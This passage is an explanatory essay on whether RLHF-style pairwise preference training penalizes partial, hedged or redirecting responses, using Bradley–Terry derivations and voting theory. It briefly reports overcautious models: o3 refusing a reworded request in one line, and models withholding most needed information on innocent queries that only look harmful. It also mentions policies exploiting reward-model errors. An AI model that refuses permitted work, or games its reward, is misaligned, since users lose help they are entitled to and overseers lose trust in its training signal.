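# Whether pairwise preference learning penalizes compromise responses

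## Responses between compliance and refusal, and how pairwise training works

Pairwise preference learning trains language models on human judgments. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and developers use many thousands of these picks to determine which responses the model should produce more often. It is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure behind most chat assistants. People have long worried that it pushes models toward full compliance or flat refusal and away from *compromise responses*, which fall between the two, such as partial, high-level or hedged answers.

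OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives the example of a request for the electrical specifications needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. A fireworks crew needs this information, but someone building a bomb might too. A request is *dual-use* if it looks legitimate but a detailed enough answer could help someone do harm. OpenAI's o3 answered in full, with calculated values and a parts list. When the researchers reworded the request to sound slightly more suspicious, while asking for the same information, o3 refused in one line. GPT-5, given the original wording, withheld the numbers, referred the user to fire-safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered a circuit template with the values left blank.

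OpenAI's earlier safety training sorted prompts into those the model should answer and those it should refuse. This is a simple explanation for o3's all-or-nothing behavior, and it has little to do with pairwise comparison. The absence of responses between compliance and refusal in a deployed model is therefore weak evidence about preference learning, since the developer may never have asked for them.

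### Five strategies, and what "middle" means

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of how people react to chatbot refusals, provides the most useful vocabulary. It takes three forms of refusal from earlier work and adds *partial compliance*, which gives general information on the request without the specific, actionable detail. One of the study's test questions was "How can I check someone's academic achievements?", which could come from an employer vetting a candidate or from someone seeking records they have no right to see. The sample answers below are illustrative.

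| Strategy | What the response does | Sample answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declines without elaboration | "I can't help with that." |
| Explained refusal | Declines and gives a reason | "I can't help with that, because academic records are private." |
| Redirection | Declines, then offers something related | "I can't explain how to look a person up, but I can explain how universities protect student data." |
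| Partial compliance | Gives general or incomplete information and never mentions refusing | "Institutions keep records of the degrees they award, and formal channels exist for confirming them." |
| Full compliance | Answers completely and specifically | "Ask the candidate for an official transcript, or contact the registrar with their written consent." |

By definition, a partially compliant response contains no refusal statement, so a reader may not notice that anything is missing. GPT-5's answer about the pyrotechnic charge opened by declining, so it is closer to redirection in this scheme, even though OpenAI presents it as an example of a "safe-completion". Two studies of "partial answers" may therefore be measuring different kinds of response.

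Calling any of these a middle response also presupposes a scale. Zheng and colleagues had 480 participants rate pre-written responses from 1 to 7 on several questions. Asked how far the chatbot had complied, participants put partial compliance 1.34 points below full compliance, redirection 3.13 below, explained refusal 3.39 below and direct refusal 4.18 below. By that measure partial compliance is in the middle, though much nearer the compliant end. Asked about ethical appropriateness, they rated explained refusal above redirection, so those two swap places. (Participants also liked partial compliance best of the four strategies that hold something back, while reward models often scored it lowest.)

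On a scale of safety the order can break down altogether. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, sorted the replies of 20 models to dual-use prompts into four modes:

- refusals, which were too rare to analyze
- high-level answers that stay on the requested topic (22% of replies)
- concrete answers to a safer, reframed version of the task (54%)
- direct answers to the original request (22%)

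An automated grader rated 52% of the direct answers unsafe, compared with 58% of the high-level answers and 19% of the reframed ones. A general answer can still reveal a mechanism or a weak point. Part of the gap may come from selection, since models could be giving high-level answers to the riskiest prompts. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that less detail means less harm. High-level and reframed answers are both compromises, but a rater who cares about safety has good reason to treat them differently.

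### Hedged answers and clarifying questions

Compromise responses also occur outside safety. The Allen Institute for AI's *Broadening the scope of noncompliance* (2024) lists requests that a model should not simply answer, even though answering would harm no one. The model might instead give a partial answer to a question about recent events and acknowledge the limits of its knowledge, summarize several views on a question of taste, or ask for clarification when a question is underspecified.

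The middle is unusually easy to define for hedged answers, because factual questions have right and wrong answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) gives the order in which a competent judge should rank four replies: a correct direct answer, a correct answer with a hedge ("I'm not entirely sure, but..."), a wrong answer with a hedge, and a wrong answer stated flatly. A hedge should therefore slightly lower the rating of a correct answer and slightly raise that of a wrong one. If the judge can't tell whether an answer is correct, whether the hedge helps depends on the judge's taste.

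A clarifying question is harder to judge in a one-turn comparison, because it contains no answer and its value appears only after the user replies. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that annotators who see one turn will prefer a complete but presumptuous answer. They simulated the user's reply and the model's next answer, and labelled the question by how well that answer matched what each user had meant. Across three base models, these labels raised answer accuracy, measured by F1, by 4 to 5% over one-turn labels. The experiment used simulated users throughout, so it did not confirm the suspicion about annotators, but it does show that one-turn labels miss useful information.

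In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on queries that look harmful but have an innocent purpose. On the first turn, the models supplied between 10.5% and 37.6% of the information the user needed. After simulated users had explained themselves over several turns, the range was 37.0% to 75.2%. The users volunteered their explanations, so the figures do not measure the effect of a model asking for one.

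### From comparisons to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard process in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on demonstrations of good answers, which gives the *base policy* ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for a model viewed as a source of responses). They then collect comparisons and use them to fit a *reward model*, typically a pretrained language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Finally, they adjust the base policy so that its responses score higher. The process relies mainly on comparisons because most people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

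Their running example includes a hedge. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions change and that the user should check recent sources. The annotator chose the second answer. The label doesn't record whether the annotator liked the caveat or only tolerated it because the name was right.

To turn choices into scores, developers usually rely on the *Bradley–Terry model*, which assumes that the chance of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores $r_A$ and $r_B$:

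$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training searches for scores that make the recorded choices as likely as possible, which means minimizing the following loss summed over all comparisons:

$$\text{loss} = \log\left(1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}\right)$$

The loss is about 0.13 if the chosen response already leads by 2 and about 2.13 if it trails by 2, so labels that contradict the current scores move them most. If 60 of 100 annotators choose A over B, and no other comparison affects the scores, the best fit puts A ahead by log(60/40), or roughly 0.4. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the loss, because it depends only on the differences between scores. A compromise response can therefore score low only relative to other responses to the same prompt.

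Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) describe what the Bradley-Terry formula assumes about people in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Each response has one true value, each annotator perceives that value with a personal bias, and the differences between those biases follow a bell-shaped (logistic) distribution. Under these assumptions, disagreement is random variation around a shared true value. A 50–50 split produces equal scores whether all the annotators were indifferent or half were appalled by one response and half by the other.

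The data are also sparse. A typical response appears in exactly one comparison, whereas Sun and colleagues note that a public leaderboard ranking 130 chatbots used 1.7 million comparisons, an average of more than 26,000 per chatbot. A reward model therefore has to generalize from features of the text, so its score for a partial answer depends heavily on what it has learned about similar texts, possibly including evasive or lazy ones.

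In the last stage, developers look for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ a response drawn from the policy. The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's response probabilities have moved from those of the base policy, and $\tau$ sets its price. Without the penalty, the policy could drift into strange text that exploits errors in the reward model. The exact solution multiplies the base policy's probability for each response by $e^{r/\tau}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. A small $\tau$ concentrates nearly everything on the top-scoring response, while a large one leaves the runners-up a share.

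Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model by inverting this solution. Up to a constant, a response's score equals $\tau$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under the base policy. Developers put that expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

### Three ways to be penalized

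The claim that pairwise training "penalizes" compromise responses can mean three things, and evidence for one may not support another. Suppose a reward model scores three responses to the same request: a full answer, a partial answer and a refusal.

| Sense | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked last | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Never first | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Undervalued | 1 | 1.2, where people's judgments warrant 2 | 0 |

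*Ranked last* is the harshest. The partial answer scores below both extremes, and training makes it rarer whichever extreme it is up against.

The *never first* case is easier to miss. Suppose a full answer, a partial answer and a refusal score 2, 1 and 0 on an innocent-looking request, and 0, 1 and 2 on a suspicious-looking one. Each type of response averages 1 across the two requests, but a system that always picks the top-scoring response will never give a partial answer. That may be correct, if people want full answers to the first request and refusals to the second.

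In the *undervalued* case, the partial answer scores higher than the full answer, but by less than it should. People's judgments would put it 1 point ahead, which corresponds to 73% of annotators choosing it, while the reward model puts it 0.2 points ahead, which corresponds to 55%. This error is harmless when picking the single best response because, as Sun and colleagues point out, only the order of the scores matters. Under a KL penalty, the size of the gap matters too. Undervaluation is also the only sense that can't be established from reward scores alone, because it requires human judgments of the same responses.

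### Two opposing expectations

There are intuitive arguments both for and against expecting pairwise training to penalize compromise responses. One argument for it is that annotators must choose between two texts, often quickly, and find it easier to credit a response that commits itself than one that holds back. Research on hedging is consistent with this. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatically confident statements 0.82, and statements expressing doubt −1.86. This looks more like a dislike of doubt than a preference for emphatic confidence, and human annotators leaned the same way. Fein and colleagues found that all five reward models they tested, one older and four near the state of the art, preferred an unhedged wrong answer to the same answer with a hedge, the reverse of the ideal order. In *Diverging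 Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) observed that reward models separate two responses about as decisively when annotators disagree as when they agree. That last result covers only pairs, so it doesn't directly show how reward models would treat a third response between the two.

Preference labels can also increase hedging. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes using DPO to train an image-describing model on preferences from an *LLM judge*, a language model that compares or grades responses in place of a human. The model hedged more on all three benchmarks after training, and its use of phrases such as "appears to be" roughly doubled. The pairwise format evidently does not by itself force a model to stop hedging.

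The other line of thought is that fitting one score to many people's choices is a kind of averaging, which tends to favor responses that few people mind. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that Bradley–Terry training tends to select the "consensus or compromise response" and to mark down polarizing ones. Under ideal conditions, this training ranks responses as the Borda count, a classical voting rule, would. The usual complaint about that rule is that it rewards blandness, which is nearly the opposite of the first worry. Both could be right about the same training run, because the first worry concerns how a single choice is made and this one concerns how many choices are combined.

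## How Bradley–Terry training combines annotators who disagree

The averaging argument rests on a theorem about the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates. A candidate earns a point from each voter for each rival that voter ranks below it, and the candidate with the most points wins.

In preference learning the voters are annotators, and the candidates are the responses in the *candidate pool*. This is the set of responses to a prompt from which developers draw the pairs to compare, together with how often each one turns up. A response's *Borda score* is the average share of annotators who prefer it to a response drawn at random from the pool. If $D(z)$ is the frequency of response $z$ in the pool, and $P(y \succ z)$ is the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $z$, then

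$$\text{Borda}(y) = \sum_z D(z)\,P(y \succ z)$$

A response drawn against itself counts as a tie, worth one half. The theorem is that, under ideal conditions, Bradley–Terry training scores one response above another exactly when the first has the higher Borda score.

### Deriving the ranking

Take a single pair, $y$ and $z$, and write $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ for the Bradley–Terry probability. With unlimited data, the pair contributes this much to the training loss:

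$$-D(y)D(z)\left[P(y \succ z)\log\sigma(r_y - r_z) + P(z \succ y)\log\sigma(r_z - r_y)\right]$$

Now raise $r_y$ slightly. The contribution changes at the rate

$$D(y)D(z)\left[\sigma(r_y - r_z) - P(y \succ z)\right]$$

which is the predicted share of wins minus the actual share, weighted by how often the pair comes up. If the current scores predict too few wins for $y$ against $z$, this pair pushes $r_y$ up. If they predict too many, it pushes $r_y$ down.

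At the minimum of the loss, the pushes from all the pairs involving $y$ cancel. Adding them up, setting the total to zero and dividing by $D(y)$ gives

$$\sum_z D(z)\,\sigma(r_y - r_z) = \sum_z D(z)\,P(y \succ z) = \text{Borda}(y)$$

The best Bradley–Terry fit matches every response's average win rate, but it may get individual pairs wrong. For example, it could predict that a response wins 70% of the time against each of two rivals when the true figures are 90% and 50%.

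The left-hand side is $f(r_y)$, where $f(t) = \sum_z D(z)\,\sigma(t - r_z)$ is the same function for every response and always increases with $t$. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher $r$, which proves the theorem. The proof does not require people's choices to follow the Bradley–Terry model.

Halpern and colleagues give this proof and trace the result to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on scoring tournaments, which contains the win-rate equation. Bradley and Terry found the equation again in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957. All of them assumed that the win probabilities came from a Bradley–Terry model. A 2009 paper by Anderson and colleagues stated the theorem in nearly its present form. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied it to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Their version covers *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects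 a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the criterion the annotator used. Training averages over all hidden context by the same rule.

The ideal conditions are demanding:

- **Unlimited data.** The derivation uses the true share of annotators on each side of every pair. Real preference data are far sparser.
- **A free score for every response.** Real reward models compute all their scores from shared parameters, which can upset the Borda order.
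- **Known pair frequencies.** Both members of a pair come independently from the same pool. If developers mostly compared partial answers with excellent full answers, and refusals with poor ones, $f$ would differ from response to response and the last step would fail.
- **A finite best score.** A response that wins every comparison has no finite best score, since a higher one always fits slightly better. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores, which solves the problem without changing the order.

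### Breadth of acceptance

The Borda score is also an average over annotators. Each annotator contributes the share of the pool that they like less than the response, which is close to 1 if they rank it first, about one half if they rank it in the middle, and close to 0 if they rank it last. A response that nearly everyone ranks fairly high will therefore beat one that a narrow majority loves and everyone else ranks last.

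This is why Halpern and colleagues expect the training to favor compromises over polarizing responses. If they are right, the worry that pairwise training drives models to the extremes is mistaken, at least for the step that combines annotators. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) extend the old complaint about blandness to language models, suggesting that the training loss itself may produce models that feel like a safe average.

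This reading slightly overstates how well compromises do, because Borda averages people's rankings and ignores how widely they are spread. Suppose half the annotators prefer a full answer to a partial one and a partial one to a refusal, while the other half have the opposite order. If the pool contains the three responses equally often, they all tie, because being everyone's second choice is worth the same as being first for half the people and last for the rest. The partial answer does much better than it would if only first choices counted, since it would then get no votes. But it needs something extra to win, such as a few annotators who like it best. The theorem is good evidence against the claim that Bradley–Terry training inherently ranks compromises last, but much weaker evidence that it ranks them first.

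Siththaranjan and colleagues also note that Borda can give annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. An annotator who wants full answers and sees the partial answer as the main rival can lower its score by ranking it below a refusal, even though they like the refusal less. Paid annotators probably have little motive to do this, but users rating a product they depend on might have more.

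### Strong feelings count for less

Annotators can care a lot about one comparison and hardly at all about another, and a label records neither. The natural benchmark is *expected utility*, the average value of a response across people when each person's strength of feeling counts in full. Siththaranjan and colleagues show exactly how Borda departs from it. Let $u_i(y)$ be the value annotator $i$ places on response $y$, and let $F_i(u)$ be the share of the pool that the annotator values below $u$. Then, for an evenly weighted pool,

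$$\text{expected utility}(y) = \mathbb{E}_i\left[u_i(y)\right], \qquad \text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_i\left[F_i(u_i(y))\right]$$

Borda replaces each person's valuation with a percentile. If someone's valuations follow a bell curve, moving a response from average to one standard deviation above average raises it from the 50th percentile to the 84th. Moving it from two standard deviations above average to three raises it by only about 2 percentile points. The same happens at the bottom, so a bad response and a catastrophic one get almost the same percentile.

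They tested this on artificial data, with options numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at its own number. From 0.8 upward, half the judgments valued an option at twice its number and half at zero, so its average value was still its own number. Expected utility therefore rises steadily across the whole range. The Borda score calculated for this setup drops from 0.90 to 0.45 at 0.8, where opinion splits, and the learned scores tracked Borda closely. The result fits the complaint about blandness, because an option worth 0.5 to everybody scores higher than one worth 2 to half the population and nothing to the rest, even though the second has twice the average value.

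The compression can also harm a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. The majority gets slightly more relevant answers, while poorer students lose information that might determine whether they can afford college. But the paper also notes that giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

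Training can undervalue or overvalue a compromise response, because annotators can give identical rankings while differing in how much they value it. In the earlier example, the rankings of evenly split annotators produced a three-way tie. If everyone finds the partial answer nearly as good as their favorite, and the opposite extreme terrible, the partial answer has by far the highest expected utility, and the tie undervalues it. If everyone finds it nearly useless, it has the lowest expected utility, and the tie overvalues it.

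Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda and expected utility produce the same order when hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every option, independently for each. This assumption describes tired or careless annotators reasonably well, but it poorly describes a dispute over whether a model should explain how to set off a pyrotechnic charge, where some responses divide people far more than others do. When it doesn't hold, the learned order can differ from the expected-utility order even if, in every pair, most people choose the option with the higher expected utility.

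### What one comparison per annotator leaves out

A different training loss would not fully solve the problem, because the labels lack much of the necessary information. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method using only comparisons pooled over hidden context can always rank responses correctly by expected utility, however much data it has.

In the simplest case, annotators split 50–50 between two responses. If each annotator answers one question and the developer pools the answers, an indifferent population and one divided into two strongly opposed camps produce the same data. A developer who wanted to favor responses that nobody hates couldn't tell from that data which responses those are.

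*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) represents each response as a list of numerical features and each annotator as a direction in the space of those features. The further a response lies in an annotator's direction, the more that annotator likes it. If half the annotators have one direction and half have the exact opposite, every comparison splits 50–50, whichever line the two directions lie along. Every response also has the same average value, zero. Yet one group strongly likes a response far out along that line and the other strongly dislikes it, while everyone is roughly neutral about a response at right angles to the line. A developer might reasonably want to rank responses by their average value minus a penalty for how much that value varies between people, but single comparisons do not contain enough information to compute the penalty.

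With two comparisons from each annotator, the developer can see which choices tend to go together. In a divided population, someone who picks the detailed answer to one dual-use question will tend to pick the detailed answer to the next, while in an indifferent population the first choice doesn't predict the second. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per annotator are enough, in principle, to recover the entire distribution of annotators' views. One comparison is also enough if the annotator reports whether the preference is stronger than a set cutoff, and almost any cutoff works. The intuition is that a divided population reports many strong preferences and an indifferent one reports hardly any.

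These results assume an idealized model in which preferences are linear in the features and developers can pose a comparison in any direction. Under the same assumptions, and with a common scale for everyone's preferences, Ge and colleagues can find the response with the highest average value from single comparisons, which is impossible in general.

Annotators usually label many pairs, but Ge and colleagues note that preference datasets typically don't retain the identifiers that would link one person's answers. Recording an anonymous identifier for each annotator could supply much of the missing information, so the practical obstacle may be smaller than the theory suggests. The standard loss would still ignore the identifier, because it treats every comparison as a separate observation.

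### Taking a majority vote first

Some developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice, which changes the voting rule. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent deployments do this, treating the minority's labels as noise.

A majority vote replaces each share $P(y \succ z)$ in the derivation above with 1 if most annotators prefer $y$ and 0 if most prefer $z$. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so responses are now ranked by the share of head-to-head contests they win. If all responses are equally frequent, this is the *Copeland rule*, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove this equivalence in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. They also show that the method always puts a *Condorcet winner* first, an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. The ordinary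 Borda ranking does not guarantee this.

Majority voting helps a compromise that narrowly beats both extremes, since a 51% win counts as much as a unanimous one. If the compromise narrowly loses to both, it ranks last, even if almost nobody dislikes it. Majority voting also removes the protection that Borda gives to broadly acceptable options. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), five people rank three colors. Borda selects red, which nobody puts last, while majority voting selects blue, which three people put first and two put last.

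Xiao and colleagues prove another result that at first seems to contradict the Borda theorem. If exactly one person labels each pair, ordinary RLHF, with no vote-taking step, also ranks a Condorcet winner first. Under the same condition, if a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, RLHF reproduces that ranking. They consider the condition realistic because a second label would double the cost.

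The two theorems are compatible. With one label per pair, every recorded share is 0 or 1, so adding up shares is the same as counting wins, and Borda and Copeland produce the same ranking. But the "majority" for each pair is then one person. If 60% of annotators would choose a partial answer over a refusal, the only label still has a 40% chance of going to the refusal. The guarantee applies to the response that won all its recorded labels, which may not be the one that most people prefer. Xiao and colleagues call RLHF's good behavior here "largely incidental", a side effect of saving money on labels.

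Single labels also probably don't stay at 0 or 1 inside a real reward model. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) analyzes models that first convert a response into an internal representation and then score the representation. Responses with the same representation must get the same score, so training effectively averages their labels. If a model represents thousands of partial answers almost identically, thousands of single labels from different people average to a share between 0 and 1. Borda then better predicts how the model treats partial answers as a class, unless the developer has already replaced the individual labels with the majority's choice.

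Neither rule handles a *Condorcet cycle* well. In such a cycle, most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Dong and colleagues give an example where each majority is two-thirds. To match those majorities, A's score would have to be log 2, or about 0.7, higher than B's, B's higher than C's by the same amount, and C's higher than A's by the same amount, which is impossible. By symmetry, the best fit gives all three the same score.

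Cycles may be common in large pools. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, study at least three annotators whose rankings are partly random. As the number of responses grows, a cycle becomes almost certain and the chance of a Condorcet winner shrinks toward zero. With three annotators, that chance is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses, so quadrupling the pool roughly halves it. A guarantee about Condorcet winners would seldom apply in a large pool of this kind. But random rankings are a pessimistic model of how people judge responses that differ mainly in how far they comply. Someone who likes full answers best will seldom prefer a refusal to a partial answer, which makes cycles much less likely.

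## When a middle option wins or loses the vote

Majority cycles are unlikely if annotators all judge responses along one line, from full answer through partial answer to refusal. Voting theorists call such preferences *single-peaked*. Each person has a favorite point on the line and likes options less the farther they are from it in either direction. In *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022) give the example of income tax, where it would be surprising if a politician whose favorite rate was 20% preferred 70% to 40%.

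Three responses allow six rankings, and four of them are single-peaked:

- full answer, partial answer, refusal
- partial answer, full answer, refusal
- partial answer, refusal, full answer
- refusal, partial answer, full answer

The remaining two put the partial answer last, a pattern that Elkind and colleagues call a *valley*. So with only these three responses, assuming single-peaked preferences is the same as assuming that nobody ranks the partial answer last.

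### The median voter theorem

In 1948 the economist Duncan Black proved that when preferences are single-peaked, the median voter's favorite cannot lose a head-to-head majority vote. If an odd number of annotators are ordered by their favorite response, from a full answer to a refusal, the middle annotator's favorite $c$ beats any rival on the compliant side. The middle annotator and everyone further toward refusal form a majority, and their favorites are at $c$ or beyond it. For all of them, $c$ is closer to their favorite than the rival is, and on the same side, so they prefer $c$. The same argument in reverse covers rivals on the refusal side. With an even number of annotators, there are two middle annotators, and their favorites can tie.

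Elkind and colleagues add that single-peaked preferences rule out majority cycles when the number of voters is odd. Voters also cannot gain by lying about their favorite. An annotator on the refusal side of the median can change the winner only by claiming a favorite on the compliant side, which moves the result further from what they want.

The median voter may prefer an extreme option to the middle one. If 51 of 101 annotators like the full answer best, the full answer wins. A partial answer wins only if each extreme is the favorite of fewer than half the annotators, but it can win with few supporters of its own. If 49% want a full answer and 49% want a refusal, the 2% who favor a partial answer are enough to make it the Condorcet winner.

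In *Agreement among Voting Rules under Single-Peaked Preference Distributions*, Mousseau, Surugue and Wilczynski prove that in a large electorate, the middle option is the Condorcet winner if favorites are spread symmetrically along the line and at least some people put that option first. They also warn that single-peaked models are far from a perfect match to real preferences.

One reason for a poor match is that responses differ in tone, accuracy and length as well as in how far they comply. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) note that Black's conclusion does not extend to options that differ in more than one dimension. Their weaker result is that, under certain conditions on how opinions are distributed, no rival can win a 64% majority against the average voter's favorite. For options on a single line, Black's conclusion survives some departures from single-peakedness. *Peak-Robust Voting Rules*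 (2026) describes a looser condition, due to Salvador Barberà and Bernardo Moreno, that still makes a median favorite the Condorcet winner.

### When only first choices count

Much of the intuition that voting punishes the middle comes from *plurality voting*, which counts only first choices. Consider the following annotators. (The shares here and in the later examples are hypothetical.)

| Share of annotators | Ranking |
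|---|---|
| 45% | Full answer, partial answer, refusal |
| 40% | Refusal, partial answer, full answer |
| 15% | Partial answer first, the other two in either order |

Under plurality voting the partial answer finishes last, with 15%. Yet it beats the full answer by 55% to 45% and the refusal by 60% to 40%, which makes it the Condorcet winner. It also wins under Borda. If the three responses are equally common in the candidate pool, its Borda score is

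$$\frac{0.50 + 0.55 + 0.60}{3} = 0.55$$

where the 0.50 is for the tie with itself. The full answer can score at most 0.52 and the refusal at most 0.48, however the 15% rank those two. Since ideal Bradley–Terry training follows the Borda order, it would put the partial answer first. The lead would be small. If the 15% divide evenly over their second choice, the best fit places the partial answer about 0.23 above the full answer and 0.37 above the refusal.

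The partial answer also loses under instant runoff voting, which eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and transfers those votes to each voter's next choice. The partial answer is eliminated in the first round. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) calls this early elimination of a centrist Condorcet winner a *center squeeze*. In *The Moderating Effect of Instant Runoff Voting*, Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg (2023) prove that instant runoff cannot elect an extreme candidate over a moderate one if voters are symmetrically distributed and not too concentrated at the extremes. Plurality voting can elect the extreme candidate even under those conditions. The guarantee does not apply to the example above because 85% of annotators are at the two ends, which is too concentrated.

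*Election methods and political polarization* (Barbaro, 2025) compares how voting rules treat candidates whom many people love and many others hate. The model has three candidates and three groups of voters. One large group ranks a polarizing candidate first, another large group ranks that candidate last, and a smaller group of moderates may rank the candidates in any order. Neither large group is a majority. Barbaro proves that in this setting, a candidate whom nobody ranks last is always the Condorcet winner and cannot be beaten under Borda. Whenever Borda elects a polarizing candidate, so does plurality, and so does majority voting if there is a Condorcet winner, but the reverse is not true.

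Whether the middle option wins depends on how much a second place is worth. Give each response 1 point for a first place, $\lambda$ points for a second place and none for a last place. Plurality voting sets $\lambda$ to 0 and Borda sets it to 0.5. A polarizing option gets few second places, so it gains little from a higher $\lambda$, and Barbaro proves that raising $\lambda$ never makes a winning non-polarizing candidate lose. In the 45/40/15 example, the partial answer earns $0.15 + 0.85\lambda$. It wins once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.43 if the 15% all prefer the full answer to the refusal, or about 0.36 if they all prefer the refusal. Borda's 0.5 is above both thresholds, but not by a wide margin.

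Counting first choices also rewards candidates for becoming more divisive. Barbaro imagines a candidate who is everyone's second choice and so receives no votes. The candidate then adopts a platform that 34% of voters love and the other 66% rank last, and wins the next plurality election. *On the Polarization Premium for radical parties in PR electoral systems* (Kurella and Barbaro, 2024) finds evidence of this incentive in international survey data. Polarizing candidates more often stood at the ideological extremes, and they did better under rules based on first choices than they would have under Borda.

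Developers would recreate this incentive if they showed annotators several responses at once and recorded only the favorite. Pairwise comparison avoids it. An annotator who wants a full answer can still choose the partial answer over a refusal, and that choice counts for the partial answer even if no annotator likes it best. The pairwise format therefore protects compromises from the best-known way they lose elections.

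That protection depends on voters supplying the comparisons. In *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026) revisited a finding that Condorcet methods elect much more moderate winners than instant runoff. Most of the difference disappeared once they modelled more realistic voter behavior, including incomplete ballots. A plausible reason is that a voter who lists only a favorite doesn't show whether they prefer the middle option to the opposite extreme, and a compromise relies on that information.

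### A majority that wants an extreme

Barbaro's result does not cover cases where more than half of people favor the same extreme option. The five-person color example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* is one such case. If the colors are replaced with responses, three annotators rank the full answer first, the partial answer second and the refusal last. The other two rank the partial answer first, the refusal second and the full answer last. Borda gives 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second.

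| Response | Points from the three | Points from the two | Borda total | Head-to-head wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 6 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Partial answer | 3 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Refusal | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

These preferences are single-peaked and the median annotator wants a full answer, so the full answer beats each of the other two responses by three votes to two. Copeland's rule therefore picks the full answer, as would training on majority-vote labels, while the Borda count picks the partial answer, as would ordinary Bradley–Terry training. Under the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores, the partial answer beats the full answer about 58% of the time, although only 40% of the annotators prefer the partial answer.

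*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* treats the Borda outcome as a mistake because a majority's favorite ought to win, and because the result depends on a third option, the refusal, that wins under neither rule. Without the refusal, the full answer beats the partial answer three to two under either rule.

Kurella and Barbaro see the same dependence as an advantage, because a third option can reveal how strongly people feel. Here, the three annotators who prefer the full answer to the partial one rank them next to each other. The two who prefer the partial answer put a refusal in between, which suggests that their preference is stronger. Borda gives this gap extra weight, which Kurella and Barbaro say is why it resists polarizing candidates. The argument has some force, but a gap in a ranking is a crude measure of feeling, and it depends on which other responses are in the pool.

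Borda does not always favor the compromise over a majority favorite. *Borda and Plurality Comparison with Regard to Compromise as a Sorites Paradox* (Hatzivelkos, 2018) considers 100 voters who all agree on their second choice. For example, 51 annotators might rank the full answer first, the partial answer second and the refusal last, while the other 49 rank them in the opposite order. Plurality, head-to-head voting and Borda would all choose the full answer, which 49 annotators put last. The Borda totals would be close, with 102 points for the full answer, 100 for the partial answer and 98 for the refusal.

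Hatzivelkos argues that a measure of compromise should penalize large disappointments more than proportionally. The proposed measure counts how many places a candidate falls below first on each ballot, raises that number to a power $d$, and adds up the results, and the lowest total wins. The partial answer is one place below first on all 100 ballots, for a total of 100. The full answer is two places below first on 49 ballots, for a total of $49 \times 2^d$. With $d = 1$, the measure gives the same result as Borda, and the full answer wins with 98. The partial answer wins once $d$ exceeds about 1.03. With $d = 2$, it wins unless at least 75 of the 100 want the full answer. Hatzivelkos does not think there is a correct value of $d$, and compares the choice to deciding how large a majority should be able to change a constitution.

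### When some people rank the partial answer last

Every annotator so far has ranked the partial answer first or second, with no valleys. Now suppose that a share $m$ of annotators put it first and a share $d$ put it last. The rest put it second and split evenly between the two extremes. Against the full answer, the partial answer gets the votes of everyone who puts it first and half of those who put it second:

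$$m + \frac{1 - m - d}{2} = \frac{1 + m - d}{2}$$

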